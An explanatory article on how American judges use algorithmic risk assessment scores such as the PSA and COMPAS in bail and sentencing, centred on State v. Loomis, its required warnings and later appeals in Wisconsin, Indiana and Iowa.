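# How judges use risk assessment scores in bail and sentencing

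## What the scores are and how they reach a judge

A risk assessment score is a number or category that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. Software computes it from a short list of facts, mainly age and criminal record. Judges in much of the United States receive these scores soon after an arrest, when they decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and after a conviction, when they choose the sentence. The score is normally advisory, so the judge may accept it, weigh it against other factors or ignore it.

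### Release before trial and sentence after conviction

The release decision usually comes at a short hearing, the first appearance. There, the judge decides whether to release the arrestee while the charges are pending, and on what conditions (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Almost every jurisdiction permits release on recognizance, a promise to return with no money deposited. Lawyers broadly agree that jail at this stage needs a strong justification, since no court has yet found the person guilty.

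Under the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), a federal judge must release the defendant on recognizance or an unsecured bond unless that would leave too much doubt about the defendant's return to court or would endanger somebody. In that case, the judge must look for the least restrictive conditions that deal with the problem, and may order detention only after finding that no conditions would. The judge considers the charge, the weight of the evidence, family ties, employment and any history of missed hearings. State laws differ in their aims. Arizona and Iowa direct judges to consider both flight and new crime, while the New York provision that Imai and colleagues cite concerns flight alone.

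Sentencing involves more than prediction, because the judge must also consider what the offender did. The U.S. Code's *Imposition of a sentence* requires federal judges to consider just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public and the defendant's need for training or treatment. An estimate of future arrests is relevant to public protection and to training or treatment, but has almost no bearing on what a person deserves. For that reason, the Wisconsin Supreme Court called a risk tool a "poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence. It did so in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the 2016 ruling that allowed risk scores at sentencing, subject to written warnings.

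### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest tool to follow, because its makers publish the scoring rules. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed it in 2013. A national initiative called Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) now helps courts to use it. The tool takes in nine facts and produces three scores, with different facts counting towards each, as APPR's *How the PSA Works* sets out:

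| Score | Facts that count towards it | Form in which the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | Pending charge at the time of arrest; any prior conviction; missed court date in the past two years; older missed court date | 1 to 6 |
| New criminal arrest | Age; pending charge; prior misdemeanour conviction; prior felony conviction; prior violent conviction; missed court date in the past two years; prior sentence to incarceration | 1 to 6 |
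| New violent criminal arrest | Current violent offence; current violent offence at age 20 or younger; pending charge; any prior conviction; prior violent conviction | Flag, present or absent |

Each fact is worth a set number of points. The software adds them up, and a conversion table turns the totals into the two scales and the flag. Race and gender are not among the facts scored. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits staff from calculating the scores by hand and requires them to report the three scores separately and list the defendant's result on each of the nine factors.

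A score of 4 on either scale does not mean a 40 per cent chance of any outcome. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, people who scored 1 succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in the places where researchers built and tested the tool, but a court that adopts the PSA does not know its local rates until it has collected its own data. The current charge affects the scores less than a newcomer might expect. For example, someone with no record who is charged with a first-degree violent offence will score very low.

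A local committee, typically of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and jail and pretrial staff, turns the scores into recommendations by drawing up a grid. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* is a typical example. One scale runs along the top of the grid and the other down the side, and each usable box holds a risk level from I to V. A defendant who scores 1 on both scales is at Level I, where the recommendation is release without supervision. Among defendants who score 2 for missed court dates, the level rises from I to IV as the new-arrest score increases. The recommendation at Levels II to IV is release with progressively closer supervision, and at Level V it is a detention hearing. The violence flag adds one level, so for a defendant at Level IV it changes the recommendation from release to a detention hearing.

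None of those lines comes from the statistics. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015) for Arizona gave the strictest recommendation, "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended", for a charge of robbery or sexual assault, whatever the scores. It raised the recommendation by one step for a charge of stalking or arson. A person arrested for the first time and charged with robbery could therefore come before a judge with the lowest possible scores and the most severe recommendation. A judge who rejected that recommendation would be departing from a local policy about robbery charges, and might fully agree with the prediction.

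APPR has since come to oppose this design. Its *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to drop automatic increases for serious charges and to remove recommendations of detention or cash bail from their grids. Judges use the newer grid, the Release Conditions Matrix, only after deciding to release a defendant, to help choose the level of support and supervision. Much of the research on judges concerns the older grids, which included recommendations for or against release or cash bail.

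The judge receives a short document. In New Orleans, intake staff score adults booked into the jail before their first appearance, except those already released on a preset bond or arrested only on a warrant, according to the Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024). In Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the printout held the scores, the recommendation and the supporting facts. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the arrestee's job and family. In a later trial, reported by Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) in *Triage Score*, Utah judges decided from electronic files without a hearing, but could search the defendant's criminal history themselves. Judges can get most of the information used to calculate a PSA score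 without the PSA.

### COMPAS, a tool built for corrections

Northpointe, now called Equivant, first developed COMPAS, the tool at issue in *Loomis*, in 1998. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) presents it as an aid to agencies that place, supervise and manage offenders. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it in 2012 for its own officers. COMPAS assessments were then included in presentence reports, which judges read before passing sentence. The Wisconsin justices acknowledged that courts were using a corrections tool in a setting with different principles.

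The risk portion that reached Eric Loomis's judge was a chart of three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Northpointe ranks the offender against a reference group and reports which tenth he falls into, so a score of 4 means that about 60 per cent of the group looks riskier and 30 per cent less risky. Scores of 1 to 4 typically count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Each agency picks its own reference group from prison, jail or probation populations, so the same person could score differently in two places on the same facts.

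COMPAS draws on the criminal file and an interview. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with his report, but not how his scores were calculated, because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. Another difference from the PSA is that the *Loomis* opinion describes no grid that converts a score into a proposed sentence. The judge had three risk scores shown as bars and some general guidance on using them. This matters for research because, without a recommendation, it is hard to say what would count as following or overriding the tool.

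### How well the scores predict, and how common they are

Researchers usually grade these tools by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to fail has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, cites AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. For nine tools used at sentencing, the range was 0.42 to 0.82, narrowing to 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

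An AUC of 0.70 means that the tool puts about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. That is accurate enough to sort a large caseload into groups with different failure rates, but not to treat a judge's disagreement in a single case as a mistake. Few studies check calibration, which is whether about 10 per cent of people with a predicted risk of 10 per cent do fail. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, because it depends partly on where police are looking. Across 11 studies of pretrial tools, accuracy was broadly similar between racial groups, but three of the studies found the tools less accurate for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that other measures of fairness might have given different results.

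The tools are now common in American bail courts. In 2019 and 2020 the Media Mobilizing Project, an advocacy group, surveyed more than 1,000 counties and found pretrial tools in almost every state (*National Landscape*). According to the group's *National Tools*, more than 60 per cent of the population lived in a jurisdiction that used one. The group found the well-known COMPAS in pretrial use in only 11 counties, compared with five states and 59 counties for the PSA. The PSA has since spread considerably. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four entire states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and about 150 other counties and cities, three of which began in 2026. No comparable count exists for sentencing, but the *Loomis* court noted that several states require judges to receive risk assessments and that others permit it.

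### Agreement, override and influence

In debates about how judges use risk scores, people confuse three measures. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the recommendation, for whatever reason. An override is a decision that goes against a recommendation the judge was given. Influence is how much seeing the score changes the decision from what it would have been in the same case without the score.

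Suppose a judge hears ten bail cases, each with a printout, and does what the tool recommends in eight of them. The agreement rate is 80 per cent, and there are two overrides. If the same judge would have matched the recommendation in seven of the ten cases without the printout, the tool has shifted a net one decision. If the judge would have matched it in eight, the tool may well have had no influence, and if in only three, it has shifted a net five. The agreement rate is 80 per cent in every version. A high rate is also unsurprising, because the judge and the software look at much the same criminal record.

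The figure of one in ten is a net figure. The printout might have moved the judge towards the recommendation in two cases and away from it in one other. It might also have changed something that a count of matches doesn't measure, such as the amount of bail.

Researchers who want to know whether the scores' influence does any good face the selective labels problem. If the tool recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have returned to court, so only the judge's lenient mistakes appear in the records. A researcher can assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, but this assumption fails if the judge had a good reason for detention that is missing from the data, such as a credible threat to a witness. A fair test of overrides has to address this problem. Researchers can measure the scores'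 influence on decisions without solving it, because courts record the decision in every case.

Unlike all of these measures, the advisory label describes what a judge is free to do. The Orleans Parish Criminal District Court describes the PSA to its judges as "an additional tool", and APPR states that it "does not replace judicial discretion". But a judge who is completely free to disregard a score might still adopt it every time, out of trust, haste or fear of blame, so calling a score advisory may not limit its influence.

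Answering that question takes two comparisons. The first measures the score's influence by comparing decisions made with it to decisions made without it in similar cases. The second compares a score that carries the label, or a written warning, with the same score without one. This comparison is much harder to find because courts already present nearly all these scores as advisory. The number of cases in which a judge agreed with the tool is only an upper limit on the number in which the score led the judge to that decision. Judges' rulings and interviews are evidence of the reasons they are willing to give, but a judge may not know what the decision would have been without the score.

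## State v. Loomis and its required warnings

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence after accepting the trial judge's statement that it would have been exactly the same without the COMPAS risk score. But the court limited what judges may use COMPAS scores for and set out the written cautions, known as the Loomis warnings, that must accompany them.

### The plea, the scores and the sentence

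Prosecutors in La Crosse County alleged that Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting in February 2013. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dismissed the other three, which included recklessly endangering safety, on the understanding that the court would "read in" those charges. A Wisconsin judge may consider read-in charges and increase a sentence because of them, but not above the maximum for the offences to which the defendant has pleaded.

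The presentence report rated Loomis high risk on all three COMPAS risk scales. In the same report, the state's Department of Corrections cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether the offender should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the court that the high scores were factors in choosing the right sentence.

Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that the COMPAS assessment identified him as "at high risk to the community". He said he was ruling out probation "because of the seriousness of the crime", and added that Loomis's criminal history, his history on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending.

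Horne sentenced Loomis to four years for fleeing, two in confinement and two on community supervision, and to seven years for driving the car without consent, four in confinement and three on supervision. The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement, and the maximum was seventeen and a half. Some summaries of the case, including Cane's study brief *State v. Loomis*, wrongly report that Loomis received the maximum.

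Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), recounted in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* that the psychologist David Thompson testified in January 2015 that judges who consulted the COMPAS bar charts ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating the danger an individual posed. Horne denied the motion. The court of appeals sent the constitutional questions directly to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which upheld the sentence in July 2016 without a dissent.

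### Earlier rulings in Indiana and Wisconsin

The justices had two recent decisions to draw on. In the first, *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana*, Justice Dickson (2010) wrote for an Indiana Supreme Court that was enthusiastic about risk tools. Malenchik had admitted receiving stolen property and being a habitual offender. The trial judge sentenced him to six years, with two suspended, and twice mentioned his high score on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). A probation officer completes the LSI-R partly from records and partly from personal judgement of matters such as the offender's attitudes and family life.

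Dickson ruled that an LSI-R score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, and that judges should not use it to set the total length of a sentence. They may use it to decide how the offender will serve the sentence, which covers treatment, the design of probation and whether to suspend all or part of the term. The tool's manual supported the restriction on length, describing the LSI-R as "never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". The court applied the same rule to low scores in a companion decision from the same day, reported in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010), in which a defendant wanted his relatively low score to count in his favour.

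The Indiana court required no written warnings and let trial judges decide how much weight to give the scores. It had some trouble telling how Malenchik's judge had used them, because the transcript lacked the punctuation to show whether the judge had called the risk of reoffending "quite high according to" the tools or had used them only to discuss what Malenchik needed. Dickson still concluded that the sentence clearly rested on other factors, such as Malenchik's long criminal record and dishonesty.

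In Wisconsin, *State v. Jordan John Samsa* (Presiding Judge Hoover, 2014) concerned a trial judge who had rejected a low risk score. Samsa had no criminal record and pleaded no contest to third-degree sexual assault of a fourteen-year-old. COMPAS rated his risk of reoffending as low. The presentence report recommended five years of probation with a year in jail, and the prosecutor asked for four years of confinement and four of supervision. The judge, David Miron, imposed the maximum of five years of confinement and five of supervision.

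Miron based part of his reasoning on a different section of the COMPAS printout, which uses bars to rate needs such as employment, housing and leisure. He called the results "off the charts". The bars are meant to show which services an offender needs, and Samsa argued that the judge had misread them as a measure of danger. Hoover upheld the sentence, calling COMPAS "merely one tool", and held that a judge may rely on some portions of an assessment and reject others. He rejected as "untenable" the idea that a judge's discretion must yield to an actuarial score.

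One Wisconsin judge set aside a low score and imposed the maximum sentence, and another cited high scores when refusing probation. Appellate courts upheld both sentences. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a judge may use an advisory score to support a severe sentence and disregard it when it favors a lenient one.

### Three due process claims

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He said that he could not check the scores' accuracy, that they described a group rather than him as an individual, and that they took his sex into account.

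Rosenberg based his accuracy argument on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a death sentence that rested partly on a confidential report. He argued that seeing the scores without knowing how the factors were weighted was like reading a recommendation without the findings that supported it. The Wisconsin justices replied that Loomis had seen everything the judge had seen, and that he could correct the answers about his record and argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

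That reply covers mistakes in the inputs but doesn't help a defendant whose record is correct but who suspects that the formula gives one part of it too much weight. The justices knew that the research was mixed. A New York study had found the general recidivism scale satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison department had declined to recommend COMPAS for individuals, and a later Californian study had found the general scale good enough but not the violence scale. Nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin offenders. The justices said that they were in no position to judge the science and had trial judges warned of the doubts, although trial judges have less time and help to assess them than the state's highest court.

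The claim about group data drew on Thompson's comparison with car insurers, which charge a teenage driver more because of what other teenage drivers have done. The court agreed that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. It said the defendant might have a valid complaint if the score were the determinative factor. But it reasoned that, as one factor among several, the score gave the judge more complete information and so helped fit the sentence to the person. The Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 per cent of cases, and the justices expected judges to use their discretion in the same way.

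This answer is stronger than it may look, because a judge who expects trouble from a man with twelve arrests is also generalising from other people with long records, only less openly. Individual treatment has to come from facts that the formula leaves out, so it depends largely on whether the judge looks for them.

The parties disagreed about how COMPAS uses sex. Loomis said that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the State said that it compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court held that either use was lawful because it improved accuracy. It reasoned that men reoffend more often on average, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women. It added that Loomis had not shown that Horne actually relied on his sex. Loomis had not brought a separate equal protection claim, and the court did not decide one.

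### The limits and the written warnings

The court rejected all three claims but still restricted the use of COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence will be. When deciding whether community supervision would be safe and effective, the judge also may not treat the score as the determinative factor. The court took the rules on prison and severity from the caution already printed in presentence reports, and described the rule on supervision as a corollary. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

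Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now list these limits. It should also tell the judge that:

- the company has invoked its ownership of COMPAS to keep back how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk;
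- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
- COMPAS was meant for the Department of Corrections' decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The caution about minority offenders drew in part on a ProPublica analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, published less than two months before the ruling. The journalists found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the justices did not take a side. They intended the warnings to change with new evidence, such as a Wisconsin validation study.

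### Where the permitted and forbidden uses overlap

The court also listed ways a judge may use a COMPAS score, some of which are hard to tell apart from the uses it prohibited.

| Decision | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prison or community | Diverting low-risk offenders who would otherwise go to prison; assessing whether community supervision would be safe and effective | Determining whether an offender goes to prison; treating the score as the determinative factor on safe supervision |
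| Severity | Helping to decide whether to suspend all or part of a sentence | Determining how severe the sentence is |
| Conditions | Setting the terms of probation and supervision; responding to violations | Nothing specific |

Suppose two offenders are both bound for prison and differ only in their risk scores. The judge diverts the one with the low score to probation, as the ruling allows, and sends the other to prison. The score has then determined who goes to prison, even though the ruling forbids judges to use it for that purpose.

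The two lists are consistent if "determine" means "settle alone". The justices seem to have read it that way, because they asked whether the score had been "determinative" in deciding whether Loomis went to prison, how severe his sentence was, or whether he could be supervised in the community. On this reading, a judge may count a high score towards a prison term if something else also supports that term. But this is a generous interpretation of the department's caution. It also fits badly with a principle the justices quoted from the National Center for State Courts, an organisation that advises state judges, that risk information should not make a sanction more or less severe at all.

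Under a stricter interpretation, judges could use low scores to keep people out of prison but could not use high scores to send them there. This fits the rule on diversion but not the permission to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, because a high score can only weigh against release. It would also have cast doubt on Loomis's sentence, since Horne cited the high scores when he refused probation.

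Indiana's distinction between the length of a sentence and how it is served is clearer, but it has the same problem. Dickson expressly allowed judges to consult the scores when deciding whether to suspend a whole sentence, a decision that can keep someone out of prison.

The Wisconsin justices found that Horne knew the limits of COMPAS because the presentence report had stated two of them. If so, he named COMPAS among his reasons for ruling out probation despite knowing the caution. His training may explain why. According to Rosenberg's brief, Horne had said at an earlier hearing on the motion that judges "consistently get training to make decisions about prison incarceration versus community supervision" with COMPAS. The printed caution contradicted that training. The case is therefore an example of a warning that failed against contrary training, but it does not prove that judges ignore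 warnings in general.

### What the judge's later statement can prove

At the January 2015 hearing, almost seventeen months after the sentence, Horne said that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his other findings and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the report had never mentioned it. The justices used this statement to support their view that he had given the score "little or no weight". They also used it to address the fact that he had sentenced Loomis before the five cautions existed, since their absence had not harmed Loomis if the score had not affected his sentence.

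Part of Horne's claim is easy to believe, because Loomis would probably have gone to prison even without the COMPAS risk scores. The COMPAS report listed twelve earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation and at least five returns to custody from parole. Horne was also convinced that Loomis had been in the car during the shooting. At oral argument, Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

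"Exactly the same" is a much stronger claim. The sentence had four separate terms, two in confinement and two on supervision, and Horne could have set each differently. To know that none would have changed, he would have had to sentence Loomis again without having seen the scores, which nobody can do from memory. He was also defending his own decision. Corroboration can itself affect a sentence, because a judge who sees an impression confirmed on a chart may become surer of it, and more severe, without noticing.

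The statement is good evidence of what Horne believed but poor evidence of the score's influence. A note of his intended sentence, written before he read the COMPAS pages, would have been much better evidence. The statement is also limited because Horne compared a high score only with no score, and did not say what he would have done with a low one.

According to Rosenberg, the court of appeals had read the same sentencing transcript differently, concluding that Horne did rely on COMPAS as a factor and noting that the State no longer argued otherwise.

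Three years earlier, in *State v. Lamont L. Travis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had been warier of such assurances. The trial judge had sentenced Travis in the mistaken belief that the law required a minimum period of confinement, and later called the error harmless. The justices went back to what the judge had said at sentencing. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Wisconsin Supreme Court sentencing based on inaccurate information is not structural error* (2013) explains that a reviewing court is not bound by the trial judge's later view. It is also irrelevant that other information might have justified the sentence if the judge based it partly on something false.

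The cases differ legally because the judge in *Travis* had the law wrong, whereas nobody had shown that Loomis's scores were inaccurate. But Loomis complained that trade secrecy prevented him from showing this. A defendant who cannot examine the formula will struggle to prove an error in it, and without proving one he cannot invoke the closer scrutiny that *Travis* offers. The *Loomis* majority cited *Travis* for the right to accurate information but did not discuss its caution about assurances made after the fact.

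The duty to name independent factors does little to fill this gap. The judge must give other reasons that could support the sentence, but the same reasons might support either four or six years in confinement. A judge who raised a sentence from four years to six because of a score could still give a complete list of independent reasons.

Those reasons are not wholly independent of the score either. Thompson testified that the bars for general and violent recidivism depended only on current age, age at first offence and criminal history. A judge who cites the defendant's record and then the score has, in part, cited the record twice. Dickson was not troubled by such overlap in *Malenchik*, because lawyers often prove a point at sentencing with several pieces of evidence. But a judge may mistake the score for independent evidence when much of it is based on the criminal record.

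### Considering, relying and giving reasons

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result and wrote to clarify that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Citing a dictionary, she defined "rely" as "to be dependent" or "to place full confidence", and "consider" as to observe, contemplate or weigh. She thought the majority had used the two words interchangeably and that readers might wrongly conclude that reliance was lawful.

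Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it is clear at the extremes. A judge relies on a score by basing the sentence on it, but not by glancing at it and moving on. The distinction is harder to draw when a judge weighs the score, which Roggensack allows, because any factor given weight will change the outcome of some close cases, and in those cases the sentence depends on that factor.

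Wisconsin's own precedents further blur the line between considering information and relying on it. Rosenberg reminded the justices that under *Travis*, a judge "actually relied" on information if the judge gave it "explicit attention" or "specific consideration", so that it formed part of the basis for the sentence. Much of what Roggensack calls considering would count as relying under that test, and Horne's remarks about probation probably would too.

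Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but would have required any judge who considers a risk tool to evaluate on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence. She thought this would keep judges up to date on the research and give appeals courts something meaningful to review. The majority requires judges to explain which factors other than COMPAS support the sentence, but not to assess COMPAS itself.

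Her proposal would have required Horne to address the department's caution in open court and explain why he was mentioning the scores in connection with probation. It would not have shown how much the scores influenced him, because a judge can accurately describe a tool's weaknesses and still give it too much weight.

Abrahamson also acknowledged that the court itself understood little about COMPAS. The justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it works, and "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without explanation and over her dissent. A trial judge with a presentence report and a page of cautions is unlikely to learn more about how the tool works.

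### Can written warnings work?

EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who called the court's faith in the secret techniques behind the scores "unwarranted" because people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect that the system is malfunctioning. If she is right, the Loomis warnings address the wrong problem, since judges who are given reasons to suspect a score may still follow it.

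It is also unclear what a judge should do after reading the warnings. ProPublica's report on the ruling, which Urban Milwaukee reprinted as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, sets out the warnings. It includes a prediction that a high score will still make it much harder to avoid prison, other things being equal, and a comment that judges may find the instructions hard to follow. The warnings contain no numbers. A judge who reads the one about minority offenders does not learn how large the disparity is, whether it exists in Wisconsin, or how much to lower the defendant's score. A judge could ignore the score or accept it in full and, either way, truthfully claim to have taken the warning into account.

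Judges also have their own reasons to rely on a risk score, and a warning about validation studies doesn't change those reasons. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), opens with the weight of the sentencing decision and presents risk tools as a potential solution to the anxiety it causes. A high score gives a judge some protection from criticism for a harsh sentence, and it makes a lenient sentence harder to defend if the offender commits another crime.

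*Algorithmic Injustice*, an article from the University of North Carolina's law school, argues that the court misapplied precedent and gave defendants no actual due process protection. Even with the warnings, a defendant cannot see the tool's weights or show what the score added to his sentence. Expert testimony and cross-examination would protect him better than a printed warning. Rosenberg pointed out that in Wisconsin's commitment cases, where the State also uses actuarial tools, experts testify about the results and the defence can cross-examine them.

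The best defence of the warnings starts from the fact that judges have to assess future risk with or without a score. The justices recalled their earlier advice to be wary of conclusions about human nature that "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment". If the court had banned COMPAS, trial judges would have relied on the criminal record and their instincts, without a comparable list of known defects to warn them.

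The cautions can also prevent particular mistakes, such as assuming that a high violence score means a violent past. According to the Department of Corrections, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence. A judge who has read that the scores describe groups at least has a reason to check the offender's record.

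Defence lawyers can also quote the warnings at any sentencing hearing without paying for an expert like Thompson, and appeal courts can hold judges to limits they had in writing. The warnings may also command more respect than the department's standard wording did, because they come from the state's highest court.

The earlier cases gave little reason for that hope. Samsa's and Loomis's presentence reports contained almost the same caution about what risk scores should not be used for, and both judges still cited COMPAS when explaining a prison term. Miron read that caution aloud at a later hearing, then defended his use of the needs bars. Neither judge, though, had seen the full Loomis warnings. Researchers have since tested the effect of those warnings in an experiment.

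## What later rulings and judges' stated reasons show

Appeal courts have done little to enforce limits like those in *Loomis*. Most defendants who complained about risk scores lost, either because their lawyers had not objected in time or because they could not prove the score had made the sentence harsher. The main exceptions are a Kansas man who won the right to see his assessment and Iowa defendants whose judges had left a score out.

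### The US Supreme Court declines the case

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to review the Wisconsin ruling. The state's lawyers, Schimel and Tseytlin, opposed the request in January 2017. In *Brief in Opposition*, they called risk assessment at sentencing a novel issue that needed more time in the lower courts. They knew of only one other state supreme court or federal appeals court that had examined it in detail. That was Indiana's supreme court, which had reached the same conclusion as Wisconsin's in *Malenchik*.

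They also argued that Loomis's claim was weak. The Supreme Court had found due process violations at sentencing only in extreme circumstances, such as a sentence based on seriously false information, and Loomis did not say that his COMPAS report was false in that way. They read *Gardner*, the decision about a confidential report, as setting a narrow rule for death penalty cases.

Schimel and Tseytlin's last argument was that Judge Horne had not based the sentence on COMPAS at all. He had said it would have been "exactly the same" without the score, which they considered reason enough to deny relief. On this view, if a judge says a score made no difference, the case is also unsuitable for deciding what the law would be if it had. They applied this reasoning to whether a judge may base a sentence on a tool that takes sex into account, saying that no court had addressed the question and that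 this was the wrong case in which to do so.

The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in June 2017. Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's ruling, so the constitutional question stayed open outside Wisconsin.

The state's lawyers attached part of the sentencing transcript to their brief. The transcript supports the view that Loomis would have gone to prison without the COMPAS score. Horne's remarks run for about nine pages before he mentions COMPAS, and even the defence had proposed eighteen months of confinement.

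The length of the sentence was much less settled. The Department of Corrections had recommended eighteen months of confinement for fleeing and two to three years for driving the car without consent, before any increase for repeat offending. Horne imposed two years for fleeing and four for driving the car. He gave reasons unrelated to COMPAS, especially the use of the stolen car in a shooting, but he also said that the sentences reflected "the risk that you pose to the public", and he had just cited the COMPAS assessment as evidence of that risk. The transcript does not show how much time, if any, the assessment added.

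### What a Wisconsin defendant has to prove

No well-known Wisconsin appeal has overturned a sentence because the judge gave a COMPAS score too much weight. The state's rules of proof help explain why, since a defendant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge "actually relied" on an improper factor. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals applied this standard in *State v. Alfonzo Morales* (2025), which did not involve risk scores. Morales claimed that his judge had punished him for staying silent.

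The transcript had to show both the explicit attention that *Travis* required and that the factor was "the sole cause of a harsher sentence". Even then, the defendant would lose if the judge's remark was reasonably connected to a proper factor. The court found such a connection between his silence and his character.

A defendant challenging the use of COMPAS would find this test very hard to meet. *Loomis* allows judges to consider the score, so a mention of it in the transcript doesn't show that the judge acted improperly. Protecting the public is a proper aim of sentencing, and a judge can connect almost any remark about a risk score to that aim. The defendant would also have to separate the score's influence from that of the criminal record, on which the score is largely based.

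Suppose two judges each add a year to a sentence because of a high risk score. One says so in court, and the other mentions only the defendant's record. The score had the same influence in both cases, but only the first defendant can show that to an appeal court. Appeal judges review the reasons the trial judge gave and can't see what the sentence would have been without the score. The lack of successful appeals is therefore poor evidence that judges are keeping to the limits on using scores, because successful appeals would be about as rare if many judges were breaking those limits without saying so.

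The warnings may not have kept up with the research. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set no timetable for revising them, and it is unclear whether the state has since changed them or completed the local validation study that was missing in 2016. The original wording, which some judges may still receive, reflects what was known ten years ago.

### Paul Zilly's six months

One Wisconsin judge said that a score had changed a sentence. In its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, ProPublica described the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools in Barron County. The prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed. But Judge James Babler had seen COMPAS scores that rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime and a medium risk for general reoffending. He told Zilly that the assessment was "about as bad as it could be", rejected the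 agreement and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

At a later hearing in 2013, the defense called Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Babler then reduced Zilly's prison term to eighteen months and said that without COMPAS he would probably have given eighteen months in the first place.

By Babler's own account, the score added six months. His estimate has the same weakness as Horne's, and he had just heard the tool's creator speak against using it this way. But Babler was admitting a mistake, while Horne was defending a sentence, so Babler is easier to believe on whether the score mattered, though his exact figure deserves less trust.

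Zilly's case came three years before *Loomis*, so the judge could not have been ignoring the warnings in that ruling. He corrected the sentence himself, and no appeal court had to find that the score had influenced him. If he had repeated that two years was the right term, Zilly would have been in much the same position as Loomis.

### Iowa's missing objections

An appeal can also fail when the judge has said openly that a score mattered. Montez Guise kicked down his former girlfriend's door in Iowa and pleaded guilty to burglary. Under the plea agreement, the prosecution recommended a suspended sentence with probation. His presentence report included only one sentence on a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised, which indicated that he should be supervised "at an intensive level".

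The trial judge cited the defendant's criminal history, his failures on probation and parole, and a new offence while he was awaiting sentence. She then mentioned the risk level, said "for that reason, I'm not accepting the plea agreement" and sent him to prison for up to ten years. Iowa's corrections staff use the risk assessment tool to decide how closely to supervise people in the community, but the judge treated its result as a reason not to leave him in the community.

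Iowa's court of appeals vacated Guise's sentence because it could find no law that authorised judges to use the tool. In December 2018 the Iowa Supreme Court reinstated the sentence. Wiggins (2018), in *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise*, wrote that the lower court had decided a point Guise never raised. Guise had argued that using the tool denied him due process, but his lawyer had not made that argument at the sentencing hearing, so the justices declined to consider it and did not rule on whether using the tool was constitutional. Guise could still bring a separate claim that his lawyer had represented him inadequately.

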